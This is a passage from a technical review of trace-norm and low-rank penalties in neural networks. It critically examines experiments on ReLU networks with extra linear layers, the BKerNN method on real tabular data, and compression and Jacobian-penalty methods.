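Parkinson and colleagues generated data from ReLU networks with 20 inputs, 21 neurons and a weight matrix W of rank 1, 2 or 5. The inputs were uniform between −1/2 and 1/2, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They then used weight decay to train networks with 1,000-unit layers, with and without extra linear layers, on 64 to 2,048 observations.

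The networks with extra linear layers predicted better than those without. As the sample grew, their squared error approached the variance of the noise, which no method can beat, and they needed fewer observations to get there. They also predicted better on inputs drawn from between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide as in training.

The second test is easier than it sounds. For a target with one direction, the non-zero singular value of W averages 50, so a typical neuron has input weights of length about 11. Its bias is at most 1/2 in size, which puts its kink within about 0.05 of the centre of the data, while the projected inputs have a standard deviation of 0.29. Most of the target's bends are therefore near the centre, and away from it the function is close to two straight lines. A ReLU network also continues in straight lines beyond its training data. The test therefore rewards a network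 for finding the right direction, but does not show whether it could predict a link function that changes shape outside the training range.

The noise was also mild. With a singular value of 50, the target has a standard deviation of about 8, so even at its highest level the noise accounts for less than 2% of the variance of the responses.

Parkinson and colleagues estimated each network's gradient outer product matrix from the test inputs and took the square roots of its eigenvalues to see how many directions the network used. Many of these singular values were far from zero in networks without extra linear layers, while in networks with them the smaller values were often many orders of magnitude lower.

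They counted a direction if its singular value exceeded 0.001. This is a very strict criterion, because a one-direction target typically has a slope of about 35. By this count, networks often used more directions than the target but fewer than 20. Networks trained with a little label noise and a well-chosen depth almost always used the same number as the target. One possible reason noise helps is that it makes validation more likely to favour stronger regularisation.

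They measured the error in the estimated directions as the largest angle between the true index space and the span of the leading eigenvectors. This is stricter than the score for BKerNN, which averages over directions. A method that finds four of five directions exactly and misses the fifth completely scores 0.8 by the average, but its largest angle is 90 degrees. The networks with extra linear layers had smaller angles, even though using only the correct number of eigenvectors favors networks that also vary in many other directions, because it ignores that variation.

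The tuning gave networks with extra linear layers a small advantage. Parkinson and colleagues tried seven depths and three strengths of weight decay, so they chose the best of 21 settings for these networks but the best of only three for those without extra layers. The validation set had 2,048 observations, 32 times as many as the smallest training set, so the smallest sample sizes understate how much labelled data the methods needed. The comparison between the two kinds of network is still reasonable because both used this validation set.

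The theorem on effective index rank does not explain the correct counts. For a one-direction target with a singular value of 50, the representation cost R_2 is about 146. With a threshold of 0.001, the theorem guarantees a single direction only if 2^(L/2) exceeds 146,000, which requires about 35 layers, but the experiments used at most nine. Either the bound is very conservative for these targets or training itself also favours few directions.

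Repeating the one-direction experiments with ordinary stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, led to similar conclusions, although the singular values dropped less sharply and the threshold for counting directions had to rise from 0.001 to 0.5. But weight decay barely reduced the weights in these runs. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and weight decay of at most 0.001, it shrinks the weights by no more than about one part in ten million per step, or about 0.6% over the 60,000 steps allowed for a training set of 64 observations. The low rank therefore probably came mainly from the way gradient descent acts on a product of matrices, and only to a small extent from the penalty.

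Extra ReLU layers did not have this effect, as an earlier section mentioned, and they did not improve predictions on one-direction data either.

### Real tabular data

Follain and Bach also compared methods on 17 real data sets from a public collection of regression problems. They kept only the numerical inputs and scaled each to standard deviation one. Most data sets had 400 training and 100 test observations, but three smaller ones had 192, 80 and 64 training observations.

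They tested BKerNN with concave versions of the trace norm and the group lasso, and compared it with kernel regression and a ReLU network, as in the simulations. BKerNN and the ReLU network mostly had twice as many neurons as inputs. The concave trace-norm version of BKerNN and the ReLU network were often the best two methods, and on average they performed about equally well. Kernel regression was often the worst, which suggests that learning directions or selecting inputs helps on many of these data sets.

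This comparison did not include the plain trace norm, so it does not show how that penalty performs on real data. It also does not show whether the concave penalty helped, because BKerNN was not run with the basic penalty. As in the simulations, λ came from a formula and the ReLU network had a fixed learning rate and number of steps, so tuning could change the ranking in either direction.

The small test sets make individual results imprecise. With 100 test observations, an R² of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05, and for the smallest data set, which has 16 test observations, the error is more than twice that. Small differences on a single data set therefore mean little, and the average over all 17 is more informative. The comparison also omits tree-based methods such as random forests, which are a standard choice for tabular data.

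### Larger networks

In larger networks, researchers have mostly used trace-norm penalties for compression. In *Trace Norm Regularization and Faster Inference for Embedded Speech Recognition RNNs*, Kliegl, Goyal and colleagues (2017) wrote the large weight matrices of a speech recogniser as products UV'. They applied weight decay to both factors, which is equivalent to a trace-norm penalty, then truncated the matrices and continued training with narrower factors. This gave a good balance between accuracy and number of parameters compared with standard low-rank training.

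In the later paper *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers* (2021), Khodak, Tenenholtz and colleagues penalised ‖UV'‖_F², the sum of squared entries of the product, instead of the squared entries of each factor. This replaces the trace norm of W with ordinary weight decay on W. Together with better starting weights, it improved compressed image classifiers and the attention layers of language models. In compressed networks the width of the factors already limits the rank, so the penalty does not need to limit it. The result is evidence against the trace norm as a general-purpose penalty for factorised layers, but it does not test whether the trace norm helps to find a small number of relevant inputs or directions.

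The more recent tests by Ghosh and colleagues on transformers, covered in the previous section, also concern compression, and their penalty is concave.

Other work penalises the trace norm of a network's Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Scarvelis and Solomon (2024), in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, made this practical for large networks. They show that if the network is a composition of two functions, one can instead penalise the squared entries of the two functions' Jacobians, much as weight decay on U and V replaces the trace norm of UV'. They approximate these squared entries by adding small random noise to the inputs and measuring how much the outputs change, which avoids computing any Jacobian. They applied the method to image denoising and representation learning.

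This penalty encourages a function to vary in few directions near each input, but those directions can differ between inputs. For a network with one output, the Jacobian at x is the gradient written as a row, so its trace norm is the gradient's length. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) at half of the inputs and (0, 1) at the other half. The average trace norm of the Jacobian is 1, the same as if the gradient were (1, 0) everywhere. RegFeaL instead puts all the gradients into one matrix before taking the trace norm, which gives 1.41 in the first case and 1 in the second. For regression with a single response, a penalty on the Jacobian at each input therefore cannot replace a penalty on the first-layer weights or on the combined gradients.
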